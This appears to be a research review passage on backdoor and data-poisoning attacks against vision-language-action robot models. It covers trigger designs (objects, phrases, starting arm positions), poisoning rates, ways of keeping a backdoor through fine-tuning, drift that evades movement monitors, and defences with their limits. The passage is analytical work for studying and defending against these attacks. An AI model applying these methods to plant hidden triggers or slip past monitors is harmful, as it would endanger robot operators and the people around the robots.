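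The BadVLA attacker can't choose what the robot does instead. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared earlier attacks on three VLA models and found that the attacks mainly made robots fail or freeze. Their own attack, BackdoorVLA, makes the robot carry out a different task that the attacker chooses. The attacker adds an object and the word "magic" to 4% of the demonstrations and replaces the recorded movements in them with the attacker's own. The model then learns the backdoor through ordinary training on this data.

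In simulation, the robot completed the attacker's sequence in an average of 58.4% of trials (75% for OpenVLA, 52% for SpatialVLA and 48% for π0-fast). The average fell to 28% on the suite with the most varied tasks, which has few demonstrations of each task. The trigger word alone worked better than the word and object together (67% against 58%), so adding a second trigger can weaken an attack. On a physical Franka arm whose normal task was to put a cup on a plate, the triggers made the robot pick up a piece of fried chicken and move it to a chosen place in 50% of trials. The robot completed its normal task in 60% of trials.

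### Starting positions and turns of phrase

Visual triggers are less reliable outside a simulator because lighting and camera angles change. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the robot arm's starting position as the trigger. A maintenance technician, for example, could set the joints at slightly unusual angles. The attacker uses a substitute model to search for a small shift that the victim model will still learn to recognise. In 10% of the demonstrations, the attacker applies this shift to the starting position and reverses every movement.

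Guo and colleagues tested five models on five physical tasks, such as opening a drawer and inserting a peg, with 100 demonstrations per task. The trigger caused failure in 89.5–98.3% of trials, compared with 54–76% for BadVLA in the same tests. Success without the trigger fell by less than four percentage points.

When the attack used random movements instead of reversed ones, its success rate on one model, SmolVLA, fell from about 90% to 68–76%, and the model's normal performance also suffered. This may explain why a simple poisoning attack failed completely in the BadVLA experiments. The false demonstrations in that attack also contained random movements, and the model couldn't complete any task even without a trigger.

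State Backdoor counts any failure as a success for the attacker, including failures that would have happened without the trigger. This matters most in simulation, where the attack had no clear advantage over BadVLA. On LIBERO's long tasks, the ACT model failed in 45.7% of trials with the trigger and 51.7% without it, so there is no sign that the trigger had any effect.

*TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test, in which the robot has to fail in a particular way. Each of four phrases causes a different failure that looks like an ordinary error. If an instruction begins "From the robot's perspective", the gripper closes too early. The other three phrases make it open too early, grasp beside the object or release the object in the wrong place.

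Such backdoors are hard to plant because the false demonstrations are almost entirely normal; in one example, only 23 movements differ from the original. TrapVLA's training therefore compares the model's output with and without the phrase, and rewards it for getting the difference right. On a physical robot with two tasks, each phrase produced the chosen error in 93–100% of 30 trials. In simulation, ordinary training on the same false demonstrations worked almost as well as TrapVLA's on π0.5, but often failed on another model, OpenVLA-OFT.

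### A whole task from 1% of the demonstrations

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduced the share of false demonstrations to 1%. A robot trained on this data ignores its instruction when a certain object is in view, and instead picks up that object and places it on a plate.

With so few false demonstrations, the clean ones tend to undo what the model learns from them. Chen, Long and colleagues (2026), in *ATAAT*, had identified this conflict as a main reason for the failure of older attacks. Huang and colleagues deal with it in two stages:

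1. The attacker adjusts the trigger object's surface pattern, size and position until the unpoisoned model pays attention to it and leans towards the target movements.
2. The attacker trains two small sets of added weights, one on clean demonstrations and one on false ones, so that clean data can't overwrite the backdoor. The attacker then merges both into the model.

The table gives averages over the four LIBERO suites. "Target success" means the robot completed the attacker's task when the trigger was present. GoBA is an earlier attack that also uses an object as its trigger.

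| Model | Normal success, clean training | Normal success, new attack | Target success, new attack | Target success, GoBA | Target success, BackdoorVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 72.2% | 75.3% | 7.7% | 10.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 93.2% | 79.0% | 17.2% | 16.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 91.1% | 78.3% | 13.3% | 17.9% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 93.2% | 80.3% | 13.9% | 16.6% |

The older attacks nearly always made the robot reach for the trigger object, but the robot then failed to carry or place it. These attacks' scores may understate how well they can work at low poisoning rates. BackdoorVLA reached 61% on OpenVLA with 2% of the demonstrations poisoned in Li and colleagues' own tests, which used different target tasks.

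The 1% figure also makes the attack sound easier than it is, because the attacker controls the fine-tuning as well as the false demonstrations. Someone who only supplied data might still succeed often. In one suite, the full attack succeeded 86.4% of the time, compared with 68.8% with the adjusted trigger but a single shared set of weights, and 20.4% with the original trigger. An attacker could adjust a trigger on a public copy of the model before uploading demonstrations, although Huang and colleagues didn't test this.

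An experiment on a physical arm used 200 clean and two false demonstrations for each of four tasks. With the trigger present, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%) and failed its assigned task in 72. Without the trigger, it completed its assigned task in 48 of 80.

### Defences and ways around them

Fine-tuning on clean demonstrations removes little of this backdoor. After 5,000 more training steps, target success in the same suite fell from 86.4% to 73.4%. Compressing or blurring the camera images had a similar effect and also made the robot worse at its normal tasks. The INFUSE attack, from *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026), targets public models that users will fine-tune. The attacker measures which parts of a model change least during fine-tuning and plants the backdoor only there.

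Newer defences try to remove the trigger from the image while the robot is working. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) looks for image regions that attract abnormal attention inside the model, masks them and reconstructs the image without them. *TrustVLA* (2026) looks for a small region that, when masked, returns the model's uncertainty to its normal range. It reduced the success of the BadVLA and INFUSE attacks without retraining the model.

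These methods can't find a trigger that isn't in the image, such as a starting position or a phrase. State Backdoor still succeeded 86% of the time when Guo and colleagues compressed the images to 50% quality. When Li and colleagues used a language model to screen instructions for BackdoorVLA's trigger, target success on OpenVLA fell only from 75% to 55%. A protective prompt stopped the attack completely, but the robot then couldn't do its normal tasks.

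*SilentDrift*, by Xu, Shang and colleagues, describes an attack that would be hard to detect by monitoring the robot's movements. Many VLA models plan a block of movements and carry it out before processing the next image, so small errors add up. An error of 0.5 mm per step moves the arm 25 mm off course over a 50-step block, although no single step looks unusual.

Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, describe a backdoor attack that the attacker can cancel. They poison 20% of the demonstrations, all with an altered arm position. Half of these have an instruction ending with a tag for "disrupt" and wrong movements, while the other half have a tag for "restore" and correct movements. The model learns to make wrong movements only when the instruction ends with the "disrupt" tag. A second version also requires a pattern in the image.

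In experiments with SmolVLA on two datasets, these backdoors succeeded 63–71% of the time with the first tag and never with the second. A test for unusual movements flagged 1–18% of triggered inputs, compared with 96–98% for State Backdoor. But two other tests caught both versions on these datasets. One presents the same triggered input twice, and the other compares the overall pattern of movements with normal behaviour.

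These success rates come from the first predicted movement on 100 recorded frames, not from robots attempting tasks. The experimenters also fed the model the altered arm position at every step, regardless of the arm's actual position, so an attacker would have to falsify the sensor reading as well as set the starting pose. The accompanying demonstration on a physical robot was scripted and did not use a poisoned model.

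### From test benches to deployed robots

The physical tests show that these backdoors can work outside a simulator, but they measure quite different things.

| Attack | Trigger | What counts as success | Attack success on a physical robot | Normal task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorVLA | Object and word | Chosen sequence of movements | 50% | 60% |
| State Backdoor | Starting position | Any failure | 89.5–98.3% | 78.6–97.1% |
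| TrapVLA | Phrase | Chosen kind of error | 93.3–100% | 93.3–100% |
| Huang and colleagues' attack | Object | Chosen task | 57.5% | 60% |

In the two attacks that impose a whole task, the robot completed the attacker's task almost as often as its own. The main limit on these attacks may be the robot's general skill. If so, better robots would also carry out attacks more reliably.

An attack's success rate in simulation is a poor predictor of its success rate on a physical robot. TabVLA, which forces the gripper open, succeeded more than 90% of the time in simulation with π0-fast but only 20% of the time on Li and colleagues' physical arm, while State Backdoor did better on physical robots than in simulation. Success rates also vary between datasets. When Syeda and Elmahallawy reproduced BadVLA on SmolVLA, it succeeded 82% of the time on one dataset and 38% on the other. SilentDrift failed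 on both.

A deployed robot would also differ from these test robots in its training and surroundings. The physical experiments used a few tabletop tasks with 50 to about 200 demonstrations each, and Huang and colleagues did not test new environments or object layouts. A company might train on a million demonstrations from many sites. Poisoning one per cent of them would mean poisoning 10,000, and it isn't clear whether an attacker would need that many or could succeed with a handful.
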